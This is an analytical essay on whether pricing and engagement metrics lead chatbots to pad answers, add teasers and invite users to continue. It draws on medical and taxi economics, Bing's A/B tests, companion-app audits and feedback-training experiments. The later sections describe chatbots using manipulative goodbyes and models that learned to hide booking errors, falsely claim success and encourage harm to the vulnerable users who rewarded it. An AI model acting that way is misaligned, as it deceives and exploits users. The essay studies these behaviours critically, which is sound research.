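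The complaints about teasers described earlier came from ChatGPT users, most of whom pay nothing or a flat fee. If pay-per-token pricing were the main cause, we would expect the loudest complaints to come from people who pay by the token. The incentive to increase engagement could still explain the teasers, but through return visits, upgrades or advertising.

The mismatch is not conclusive. ChatGPT has so many users that it would attract the most complaints even if teasers were equally common in all products, and developers who buy tokens can tell a model to leave out closing offers. A company may also train one model for both its subscribers and its pay-per-token customers, so a habit that is profitable in one product could appear in the other.

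Business customers have begun to watch their bills. Some companies had encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. The Business Times' *The end of tokenmaxxing?* reports that Walmart has since capped the use of an in-house agent, and that Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month per tool on certain AI coding tools. CJ Combs, a sales director at the consultancy Columbus, told IT Brew that he began the year with a subscription mindset, in which another prompt seemed to cost nothing. After hitting usage limits and watching prices change, he now thinks a problem through before giving it to a model.

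However, a budget may not catch the cost of closing offers. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's business users who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. In the earlier worked example, an accepted offer cost the customer about 1.2 cents. An employee who accepted ten every working day would add about $2.70 to the monthly bill, which few managers would notice.

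### Does competition punish a wordy model?

Competition limits the incentive if buyers leave sellers whose models use too many tokens. The largest body of evidence on price comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models from different developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens, without access to the text of the conversations. Across models, 10% lower prices were associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet was used somewhat more.

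This figure does not show how customers would react if one seller changed its price. Better models tend to cost more, and their quality attracts users, so the comparison hides some of the effect of price. If the figure did measure customers' reaction, a seller who halved its price would sell only about 4% more tokens, and almost any seller could raise its revenue by charging more. That is hard to reconcile with The Business Times' report that OpenAI was considering large price cuts because it expected similar ones from Anthropic.

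Aubakirova and colleagues also find that hobbyists and automated development pipelines tend to use cheap models, while companies pay high prices for tasks that matter to them. The data come from a single platform and leave out much business use, and all the researchers work for OpenRouter or a16z.

The study is also limited as evidence about wordiness because it measures use in tokens. If one model needs 400 tokens for an answer and another needs 600, the second appears 50% more popular even when both answer the same number of questions. The price per token doesn't reflect this difference in length either. If the first model charges $10 per million output tokens and the second charges $8, the second looks 20% cheaper, but its answer costs 0.48 cents and the first model's costs 0.40 cents.

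The same problem occurs in real products. OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.5 than for its predecessor, and shorter answers were supposed to offset part of the increase. The Decoder reports that costs had still risen by 49 to 92%, depending on input length, when OpenRouter analysed actual use. Google charged three times as much per token for Gemini 3.5 Flash as for the previous version. The new model also took more steps in a standard set of tests, and completing them cost more than it did with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's flagship at the time.

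Some sellers now compete on the cost of a whole task. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. It attributed the reduction to "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency", achieved "while preserving our margins", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic did not say how much of the reduction came from using fewer tokens. Because the company earns most of its money from usage, its choice to advertise lower bills suggests that it expects large customers to compare them. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

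Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's accounts that in the first half of 2026 the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. On average, then, another paid turn brings in far more than it costs. But Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, which would leave it little to gain from padding answers.

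If demand fell, extra turns would help Anthropic cover its fixed computing costs. The company has signed long contracts for computing power and must pay for some of it even if it goes unused. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could squeeze its margins if demand slows. Customers would also be harder to keep, particularly if prices kept falling. Token prices dropped 35% between the end of June and 20 October, according to figures from the expense management firm Ramp that Asianet Newsable cites via Axios.

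Competition on cost per task also penalizes long answers more effectively than it penalizes offers to continue. An automated test counts the tokens a model uses to finish the job, including any closing offer, but not the turns that follow if someone accepts the offer. On the bill, those turns look like any other questions the customer chose to ask.

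## How could payment change a model's style if nobody decides that it should?

Mechanics, doctors and taxi drivers often advise a customer on how much to buy and then sell it to them. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer has to take the seller's word for what is needed and often can't judge it afterwards either. *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) lists three ways a seller can exploit this. Overtreatment means supplying more than the customer needs, undertreatment means supplying too little, and overcharging means billing for something that wasn't supplied. A padded chatbot answer resembles overtreatment. A teaser begins as undertreatment, because the first answer leaves out something the user wanted, and a false token count would be overcharging.

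Supplier-induced demand is the extra demand that arises when a seller's advice leads customers to want more than they would if they knew what the seller knows. Most research on it concerns doctors.

### What happens when doctors' fees change

Medicare, the US public insurance programme that covers nearly everyone over 65, pays doctors from a national fee schedule and adjusts the fees for local costs. In 1997 the government merged its 210 payment areas into 89, which raised doctors' pay for the same work in some counties and lowered it in others, for reasons unrelated to their patients. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health*, used the merger as a natural experiment, comparing the care that doctors provided before and after it in the claims of a 5% sample of patients from 1993 to 2005. In their main sample, fees rose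 by an average of 1.8% in the counties that gained and fell by an average of 1.5% in those that lost.

On average, a 2% rise in fees led to 3% more care, so Medicare's spending on that care rose by about 5%. The full increase in care took several years. The number of services hardly changed, but the average service became more intensive. Fees strongly affected the use of elective procedures such as cataract surgery, but barely affected dialysis and cancer procedures. Among heart patients, the extra care had no significant effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks, although these estimates are imprecise.

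This pattern fits a payment effect that is strongest where medical need leaves room for judgement, but it doesn't prove that doctors talked patients into treatment. Higher fees may also have made it worthwhile to treat people who had gone without useful care. Clemens and Gottlieb also found modest evidence that higher fees led non-radiologist doctors to provide their own MRI scans. A doctor who has bought a scanner may order more scans without thinking about the fee each time, so a payment rule can change everyday habits through a single decision.

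Studies of caesarean births show how hard such effects are to measure. The economists Gruber and Owings reasoned that obstetricians lose income when fewer babies are born, and can recover some of it by performing more caesareans, which pay better than vaginal births. In US data, a 10% fall in fertility was associated with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a caesarean. A later study found that higher fees were also associated with more caesareans. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* repeated that analysis with the same data and attributed much of the effect to coincidental trends, but still found an increase of about one percentage point for every extra $1,000 in the fee. Comparisons of chatbots before and after a price change have the same problem, because companies often release new models around the same time.

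### Taxis in Athens

Overtreatment is easier to measure in a taxi, because an observer with a map can see which kilometres were unnecessary. In *Don't get taken for a ride*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) had five undercover experimenters take 348 taxi rides on 16 routes in Athens, working in groups of three. One passenger named the destination in Greek. Another also spoke Greek but added that he didn't know the city, and the third gave the same explanation in English.

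Most drivers were honest, but the two passengers who claimed not to know the city got detours about twice as long, on average, as the apparent local's. Drivers also overcharged about 20% of the English speakers, compared with around 5% of the others.

In the 2011 working paper, based on 174 rides, drivers took apparent locals about 5% further than the shortest route and other passengers about 10% further. Detours of at least 5% occurred on 45% of rides, while overcharging occurred on only 11%. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest this is partly because a driver can always claim that a detour avoided traffic but has no such excuse for a false bill. Similarly, an extra turn with a chatbot can pass for helpfulness in a way that a false token count cannot. Passengers who looked rich also got longer detours in the working paper, but income seemed to make no difference in the published study.

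### A model receives no fee

The Athens drivers owned their taxis or leased them for a fixed sum of about €35 a shift, and they kept the fares, so a driver who chose a detour also gained from it. Doctors in the Medicare study were often in a similar position. Clemens and Gottlieb cite surveys in which 60% of US physicians were self-employed and 85% of those in group practices had pay linked to revenue from patient care. Balafoutas and colleagues point out that mechanics and doctors on a fixed wage have a weaker incentive to oversell. A language model has no wage and gains nothing from another paid turn.

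*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses "incentive" in a narrower sense, in which an AI system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. That reward doesn't reflect the customer's bill unless the developer includes the bill or something that rises with it. Even when a behaviour increases the reward, a model may not learn it, for example because it had too little data or training.

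The company receives the money, so its incentive can affect the model's style only through some process that shapes the model. Training could reward the style. Selection could also favor it without rewarding the model, if the company keeps versions that have the style and discards those that don't.

### Carriers inside training

A model may learn to offer further help because the people who rate its answers like offers that seem considerate. Raters don't pay for the tokens or have to read what comes next, so an offer is no burden to them. Suppose that two answers are otherwise equally good and raters choose the one with an offer 55% of the time. Few raters would notice such a slight preference in themselves. But over 10,000 comparisons the offer would win about 5,500 times, while chance alone would rarely take it past 5,100. Training could easily pick up a difference that large. Nobody intends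 the result and price plays no part in it, so a charity that gave its model away could end up with the same habit. Raters' preferences would encourage offers more than teasers, because a rater comparing two answers may notice that one leaves something out.

Training on user feedback is different because users can respond to an invitation by pressing thumbs-up, sending another message or leaving. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system trained on approval, clicks or watch time can score well by manipulating people. Their example is a video service that draws users into a long series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already spent. OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025 showed that user feedback can contribute to a style nobody asked for.

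Whether training favours incomplete answers depends partly on how the developer adds up the feedback. Suppose users score each reply from 0 to 1, and a complete answer averages 0.8. An answer that omits a detail averages 0.7, but half the users ask for the rest and score the second reply at 0.7 too, so the total per conversation averages 1.05. Training on the total score per conversation would then favour the incomplete answer, by 1.05 to 0.8. Training on the average score per reply would favour the complete one, by 0.8 to 0.7. A developer could choose the total simply because it wants to reward helpfulness over a whole conversation. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that optimising over a longer period gives a system more opportunities to manipulate people.

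A developer can choose a training signal without choosing the style it rewards. Payment affects that signal if the developer treats spending as feedback or gives more weight to customers who spend more, which could favor longer answers. Payment could also favor shorter answers, because users who watch their bill may give lower scores to padded ones.

### A bug that made Bing more money

Payment could also change a model's style through A/B tests. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a classic warning about such tests, in which a bug caused Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to show some users very poor results. Two of the main measures Bing's managers used to judge its progress then improved. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

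When a bug made Bing's search results worse, people who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. Bing counted an identical query repeated within half an hour only once, so such repeats don't explain the increase in searches. Users also clicked on more advertisements, which hadn't got worse and so looked more relevant next to the poor results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which can earn more at first but loses customers over time. They infer that Bing would lose users in the same way, but don't report measuring that loss for this bug.

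Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches, and for Bing that meant more queries. Kohavi and colleagues broke the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of use that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't show which version is better in an A/B test, because the design of the test fixes how many users see each one. Queries per session should usually go down, since a good search engine gets people to their answer quickly. However, a fall can also mean that users gave up, so it is a good sign only if they completed their task. Sessions per user should go up, assuming satisfied people come back more often.

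Suppose a user normally makes 20 queries a month, in ten sessions of two queries each. A bug then worsens the results, and the user has 9.5 sessions of 2.4 queries each. The total rises 14% to 22.8, so a team that looked only at the total would keep the bug, even though the user comes back less often.

Bing's team made sessions per user a key component of its main criterion for judging experiments. Kohavi and colleagues recommend against judging experiments by the number of queries alone, or by revenue per user without other constraints. They would have preferred to count the tasks each user brought to Bing, but had no good way to identify those tasks.

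Queries per session in a search engine correspond to turns per question in a chatbot. An answer that leaves out a step can increase the number of turns, just as poor search results increased queries at Bing, and revenue rises too when the customer pays per token. The Bing case shows that a usage metric can improve when a product gets worse, even if nobody planned to make it worse. It also shows that a company can notice this and change the metric, although a 30% jump in revenue from obviously bad results is much easier to notice than the effect of a closing line in a chatbot's answer.

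The new metric has weaknesses too. If an answer lacks a step and the user comes back an hour later to ask for it, that counts as a second session. A teaser that gets people into the habit of returning would also raise the number of sessions. An AI company that judges its A/B tests by return visits has avoided Bing's original mistake, but it may still select for answers that invite users to continue.

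Pricing matters when a team measures revenue per user, which under per-token pricing rises whenever answers get longer, but not when it counts return visits, which are useful to track under any billing scheme. In the earlier example of a 500-token question and a 600-token answer, a version that wrote 5% more text would bring in about 4% more revenue even if users behaved the same way. Bing (2013) reported that it was not uncommon for its experiments to shift revenue by 1% in either direction unintentionally, so a team would probably notice a gain of 4%.

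A team can adopt the version that does best in a test without understanding why it did best. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. When people predict results this badly, which features are kept depends more on the metric than on what the designers intended.

### Choosing, repairing and surviving

Selection also happens before the public sees a product. Microsoft once tested six designs for a box on its property site, which earned referral fees by sending visitors to partner sites. It judged the designs by average revenue per user, and the winner raised revenue by almost 10%. AI developers can similarly choose between candidate models using ratings, test scores or costs.

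Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten candidate models. On average, the candidates end 40% of their answers with an offer of further help, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and this share has a weak correlation of 0.3 with the score. The winner will then end about 45% of its answers with an offer, on average. That is a small change, but if each release builds on the previous winner, and the variation and correlation stay the same, the share reaches about 63% after five releases, even though nobody has looked at how answers end. Pricing affects the choice if the developer also considers expected revenue or computing cost. Considering revenue favours wordier candidates under per-token pricing, while considering cost favours briefer ones under a flat fee.

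Repairs can have a similar effect, because companies tend to notice a fault sooner if it loses them money. Suppose that each week a product develops one fault that makes conversations longer and one that makes them shorter. When customers pay by the token, the shortening fault reduces revenue, so the company fixes it within a week, while the lengthening fault brings in money and lasts eight weeks. At any given time, the product then has eight faults that lengthen conversations and one that shortens them, though nobody introduced any of them on purpose. Pricing has a more direct effect here than anywhere else, because under a flat fee the same lengthening fault would cost the company money and get attention sooner.

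A company can guard against this. Kohavi's later textbook, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, which has the same title as the 2012 paper, describes an alert at Bing that goes off when an experiment's revenue is suspiciously high. The cause is usually a serious bug, such as software that records the same revenue twice. In one case, the alert went off a few hours into a test of a new layout for ad titles. The gain was real. The layout increased revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the US, with no significant harm to the main measures of user experience. An AI company could set similar alerts for sudden rises in turns per question or tokens per answer.

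Finally, selection can act on whole companies. Those whose products people use more may grow faster and attract more investment, and rivals copy them. A style that increases use could spread this way even if no company ever measured it. Price matters because it determines whether heavy use helps or hurts the seller. A company that sells unlimited use for a small flat fee can go bankrupt because its product is popular. Selection among companies is probably the weakest of the six carriers, because there are only a few large developers, their models change much faster than companies fail, and a company can succeed for many reasons unrelated to how its chatbot ends an answer. Copying also blurs the effect of price. Developers sometimes train on answers from other companies' models, so a habit that began under per-token pricing could turn up in a subscription product.

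### Between design and accident

Some cases fall between designed and emergent optimisation, because people can choose a process knowing only part of what it will do. For example, a team may choose a metric without considering the style it rewards.

It then matters what the team could have foreseen. Carroll and colleagues discuss a philosophical account in which one person can manipulate another without intending to, by pursuing a goal and being reckless about how to reach it. The same idea applies to teams that choose metrics. The Bing case was published in 2012, so a team that rewards messages per user today could have foreseen that answers might become less complete, and "reckless" describes that team better than "designed" or "emergent" does.

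The same applies when a team notices a profitable fault and leaves it alone. If a manager reads that a bug is producing teasers, sees that revenue is up and closes the report, the teasers count as deliberate from that day on. More often, perhaps, the report stays open with a low priority and nobody decides anything. One way to judge such a case is to check how quickly the same team fixed a fault of similar size that cost the company money. If the team fixed that fault in three days but has left the profitable one for three months, the difference is better evidence of the company's priorities than any statement of intent.

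Knowledge can also be split within a company. The finance staff may know that revenue per conversation has risen, while the people who train the model know that its answers now end in more questions. If the two groups never share what they know, nobody knows that the questions are raising revenue. The company still profits from the habit and keeps it, though nobody planned it.

A team can also have mixed motives. Suppose it finds that users like the offers of further help at the end of a model's answers, and that these offers also increase sales, so it keeps them. The revenue explains the decision only if the team would have removed the offers if they hadn't increased sales.

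The model's own intent is a separate matter. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour will affect some objective. A model that has only learned to end answers with a hint doesn't meet that description, but its users still have to ask again. They also stress that talking about a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

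### Would the style differ if customers paid another way?

Arguments about intent are hard to settle from outside a company. A more useful test is whether the product would answer differently if customers paid for it in a different way and nothing else changed. The ways payment could affect style lead to different predictions, and each would leave its own evidence.

| Carrier | Evidence it would leave | Effect of changing only the billing |
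|---|---|---|
| Raters' taste | Preferred answers end with offers more often than rejected ones | None, unless raters see the cost |
| Training on user feedback | Invitations become more common during this stage of training | Probably small, and users who see a bill may mark down long answers |
| A/B tests | Winning versions contain more invitations than losing ones | Little if the metric is return visits, more if it is revenue per user |
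| Choice among candidates | The released model uses more invitations than the rejected candidates | Depends on whether revenue or computing cost affects the choice |
| Slower correction | Faults that lengthen conversations last longer than faults that shorten them | The pattern weakens or reverses under a flat fee |
| Survival of firms | Invitations are more common in the products of firms that grew than of those that failed | Slow, and visible only across many firms |

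Most of this evidence is in companies' internal records. Outsiders can study preference data that developers publish, or compare products from sellers who charge in different ways.

Researchers matched New York taxi trips with Uber trips on the same routes in the first half of 2016. On airport trips where both charged by distance, the taxis drove about 8% further on average. On trips to and from John F. Kennedy airport, where taxis earned a flat fare but Uber still charged by distance, the two drove similar distances, according to the researchers' article on the economics website VoxEU. If taxi drivers were worse at finding their way, they should have taken longer routes to Kennedy too. The gap was also absent on trips outside the airports, mostly within Manhattan, where the next passenger is close by and a detour earns a driver nothing extra. An AI company without spare capacity is in a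 similar position, because it could use the capacity spent on a longer answer to serve another customer.

A similar comparison of chatbots would need more care because companies choose how they charge. If products billed by the token turned out to be wordier, the wordiness might have caused the pricing. GitHub moved Copilot to usage-based credits partly because long sessions had become expensive to serve. Clemens and Gottlieb avoided this problem because the government had redrawn the payment areas for administrative reasons. The best equivalent would be a billing change forced on a company from outside, for example by a regulator or by a platform that resells its model.

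The comparison would also have to run long enough. Each 1% rise in doctors' fees increased care by about 0.8% in the short run and by almost 2% some years later. An AI company can rewrite a system prompt in a day, but a new price cannot change a model that has already been trained. Unchanged answers in the weeks after a billing change would rule out a quick change to the instructions, but the new price could still influence the next model.

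If per-token pricing lengthens conversations, the effect should be largest for open-ended requests such as career advice, where another turn is always possible, and smallest for tasks with a clear end, such as translating a sentence. It should also be larger for people who can't easily tell whether an answer is complete. Similarly, higher fees increased cataract surgery much more than dialysis, and Athens taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who didn't know the city. A general habit from preference training would better explain an equal increase in invitations to continue across all requests and users.

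A comparison within one company, such as between Copilot's two groups of subscribers, could miss the effect altogether, because token revenue may have influenced which model both groups receive. A researcher would then have to compare the company's successive releases as its sources of revenue changed, or compare companies with different sources of revenue.

A company could test the effect of its metric separately from the effect of its billing. If it stopped judging new versions by return visits, kept its prices the same, and found that later models ended fewer answers with an invitation to continue, selection for engagement would explain at least part of the habit, whether or not the company charged by the token.

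## Do invitations to continue work, and do models learn them from user feedback?

A model can learn a closing line from user feedback only if the line changes what users do.

Some direct evidence on the effect comes from companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends, romantic partners or fictional characters. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye.

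### Goodbyes in companion apps

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer collections. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

The researchers then audited six popular apps, with 200 goodbyes in each. GPT-4o played the user for four messages, after which the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them classified the chatbot's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

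The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. About 16% of the manipulative replies hinted at something the user would gain by staying, which is close to a teaser. Such hints followed roughly 6% of all goodbyes in the five apps.

The audit doesn't show where these replies came from. De Freitas and colleagues say they may have come from training, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as possessive will produce possessive goodbyes whatever the company rewards.

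### What one more line can do

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. One was a neutral farewell and the others used tactics from the audit. Participants could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

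| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further seconds, on average | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" first | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
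| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell, and the teaser worked best by a wide margin. It added about 82 seconds and 3.4 messages of about five words each. The paper's headline figure is an increase of "up to 14×", a ratio that is so large mainly because hardly anyone wrote anything after the neutral farewell.

De Freitas and colleagues compared the "one more thing" teaser with a neutral farewell that closes the conversation, but not with an ordinary offer such as "Is there anything else you'd like to talk about?" Any reply that called for an answer might have produced part of the effect. Their experiment shows that a teaser keeps people longer than a goodbye does, but not that it keeps them longer than a polite offer would. The participants were also paid and instructed to wait for Jessie's reply, which someone closing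 an app at home might never read.

The researchers repeated the teaser test with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population. Half had chatted for five minutes and half for fifteen, and the teaser worked equally well on both groups. This suggests that a teaser doesn't depend on a bond between the user and the chatbot, which makes the result relevant to general assistants.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

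Participants rated how Jessie's reply made them feel, and the researchers tested which feelings could explain the extra engagement. Curiosity explained part of the teaser's effect. For every tactic, anger was linked to more messages and words but not to more time, which fits people sending a quick objection. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. In the repeat experiment, the teaser raised average curiosity from just over 50 to about 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

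The experiment shows that the teaser made people more curious. It is less clear that curiosity made them stay, because the researchers varied the message rather than curiosity itself, and participants gave their ratings after they finished chatting.

Participants' replies support the same explanation. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. Everyone who stayed after the teaser showed curiosity, often with a reply like "Sure what is it?" Across all the tactics, 75% of those who continued repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. When Jessie pretended to grab one participant by the arm, they offered to come back after eight in the evening.

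When engagement is measured by counting messages, a reply like "You can't stop me" counts as much as a question. A model trained to increase that count would be rewarded for annoying people as well as for interesting them.

Begging and grabbing annoyed people and made them much more inclined to abandon the app, criticise it in public and hold the company legally responsible, as the last column of the table shows. The teaser had none of these effects, although people did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. In terms of the earlier break-even calculation, it raised the number of turns with no sign of driving users away. However, these participants read a single message from an app they had never used. People who see a teaser under every answer may react differently, and those who complain about ChatGPT's endings often complain about the repetition.

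### Long conversations in delusional spirals

Fifteen-minute experiments can't show what happens over months of use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in connection with a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 labels for messages, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and had a language model apply them.

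They then ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with others. It predicted how many more messages would follow each one, given whether the message carried a certain label and how far through the conversation it came. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Claims that the chatbot was sentient were also associated with longer conversations, apparently by more than 50%.

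Declarations of love don't necessarily keep people talking, because someone already absorbed in a conversation is more likely both to declare love and to carry on. The chatbot also often follows the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages.

Controlling for a message's position may not solve the problem. If position means the share of the conversation that has passed, a message halfway through a 20-message chat has 10 messages left, and one halfway through a 200-message chat has 100. If romantic messages occurred mostly in long chats, the regression would show many more messages after a romantic one than after an ordinary one, even if no message affected the length of any chat.

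The sample is also a problem, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of heavy chatbot users who came to no harm. They say that their work shows correlations and that establishing causes will take other studies, but they use causal language in their conclusion, where they write that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations.

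The study provides little evidence about closing offers, because none of its 28 labels covers offers or questions. One chatbot reply quoted in the study does propose exploring the user's idea "more deeply" because it has huge potential. The study gives this as an example of flattery, but it is also a proactive offer. Flattery and offers can be hard to separate in conversations like these, since an offer to continue implies that the user's idea deserves more time.

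### From a farewell to a factual answer

This may also apply to someone who has just asked how long to boil an egg. The teaser about the grey yolk is much like "one more thing", and the experiments suggest that curiosity works on near-strangers. The egg teaser may even be stronger, because it concerns a problem the user already has.

The size of the effect won't carry over to factual answers. Jessie's users had just said they were leaving, so almost any reason to stay produced a large ratio. Someone who has received a factual answer may well have another question anyway. If half of users would have sent another message unprompted, a closing line could at most double that share.

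A polite offer differs more, because it tells users exactly what they would get. "I can also give you times for soft-boiled eggs" leaves little to be curious about, and people who don't want soft-boiled eggs can ignore it. Some of them may still reply out of politeness. At the prices in the earlier worked example, a user who answers "no thanks" and gets a 20-token acknowledgement pays about $0.0036, a third of the cost of the original question, because the model has to read the whole exchange again.

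An experiment could settle whether these invitations work by randomly assigning users of a general assistant to receive the same answers with no closing line, a polite offer or a teaser. It would need to count tasks as well as turns, and run for weeks to see which users came back.

### Rewarding conversation length at Chai

Of the five apps with manipulative goodbyes, Chai had the fewest. Its developer, Chai Research, has published an unusually frank account of optimising for engagement. The company calls user retention its "north star metric", but retention takes 30 days to measure, so it uses conversation length as a quicker substitute.

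In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe a chatbot they made by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature. They also trained a much smaller scoring model on records of past conversations. In the simplest version, each chatbot reply counted as a success if the user sent another message and a failure otherwise. When a user wrote to the app, the chatbot drafted four replies, the scoring model estimated how likely each was to keep the user talking, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

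In a live A/B test, conversations were about 51% longer when a scoring model trained on 12 million replies chose among the chatbot's drafts. The chatbot itself was unchanged. The abstract claims an increase of up to 70%, but the highest figure in the body of the paper is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a better chatbot. The paper is a rough preprint with an "X" in place of some results, and most of its authors worked for Chai. Still, it tested large numbers of real customers, which few studies of engagement can do.

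In a 30-day test of three scoring models, Irvine and colleagues found that longer conversations did not necessarily mean more loyal users. One model predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button to get a different one, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
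|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting for continued conversation lengthened sessions most but did least for retention. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact gaps between them are unreliable. This resembles Bing's experience, in which queries per session and sessions per user could diverge.

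A seller that charges for every message would care about both columns. If the average user who remains on day 30 holds the same number of conversations in every group, messages per person who originally joined rise by about 39% in the first row, 29% in the second and 52% in the third. On this rough calculation, a seller would profit most by prolonging conversations only with replies that people accept, which would tend to rule out the most irritating hooks.

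High star ratings from users also did not reliably go with longer conversations. A scoring model that selected replies likely to get the top rating lengthened conversations by only about 1%, too little to distinguish from chance.

Chai chose its target because it wanted people to use the app more, so this is designed engagement optimisation. The paper doesn't report which habits the scoring model favoured. One possible answer comes from a summary of MLST's *Blurring Reality*, a podcast episode that Chai paid for. According to the summary, the episode covers what happens when training for engagement leads an AI to end every message with a question. If that describes Chai's own models, it is the emergent habit at issue here, but a summary of a sponsored interview is weak evidence. The audit of goodbyes doesn't help much either, because it took place two years after the paper, and Chai may have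 changed its models and methods by then.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* used people's conversations with BlenderBot, a research chatbot from Meta, to train new versions. Optimising for conversation length could make the replies more controversial or unfriendly than before, while optimising for positive reactions could make them less so. This fits the angry messages to Jessie, since people also reply to provocations.

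### Learning to please simulated users

Chai's scoring model chose among replies the chatbot would have produced anyway. Training, by contrast, can make a model produce replies it would almost never have given before. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

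In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model estimated whether those users would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers never told the model how to win approval. They trained it towards the conversations with good feedback and away from those with bad feedback, then repeated the process with the new version.

One of their four settings was a booking service. The model tried to book a ticket, the booking tool returned an error, and the user, who couldn't see the error, tended to give bad feedback when told about it. During training, the model stopped mentioning the error. It sometimes claimed that the booking had gone through or cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. It also learned to carry on as if nothing had happened, for instance by asking the user for more information. Such a request is a follow-up invitation of a sort. The model had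 no use for the answer, and asking delayed the bad news, though the request looked like a clarifying question.

In the other settings, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted encouragement, to play down the risks of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political opinions. Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

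Williams and colleagues built part of this outcome into the experiment. They wrote the instructions for the simulated users who rewarded the harmful behaviour, so the model only had to discover which behaviour earned the reward. They reply that a few such users are enough. In a version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred honest advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups by how users described themselves, and it misbehaved mainly with the 2%. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say outright that those users were gullible.

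If models can learn invitations to continue in the same way, they may aim them at the users who respond. A researcher who counted invitations across all users, or in tests with neutral questions, could then find few even if a minority of users received them constantly. Standard tests missed this kind of targeting in the experiment. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

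Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed success. Adding examples of safe behaviour made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking service, this stopped the model lying about successful bookings, but it then steered more users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to recognise. By analogy, a developer who filters out obvious teasers may get a model that offers help more often, if those offers also earn good feedback.

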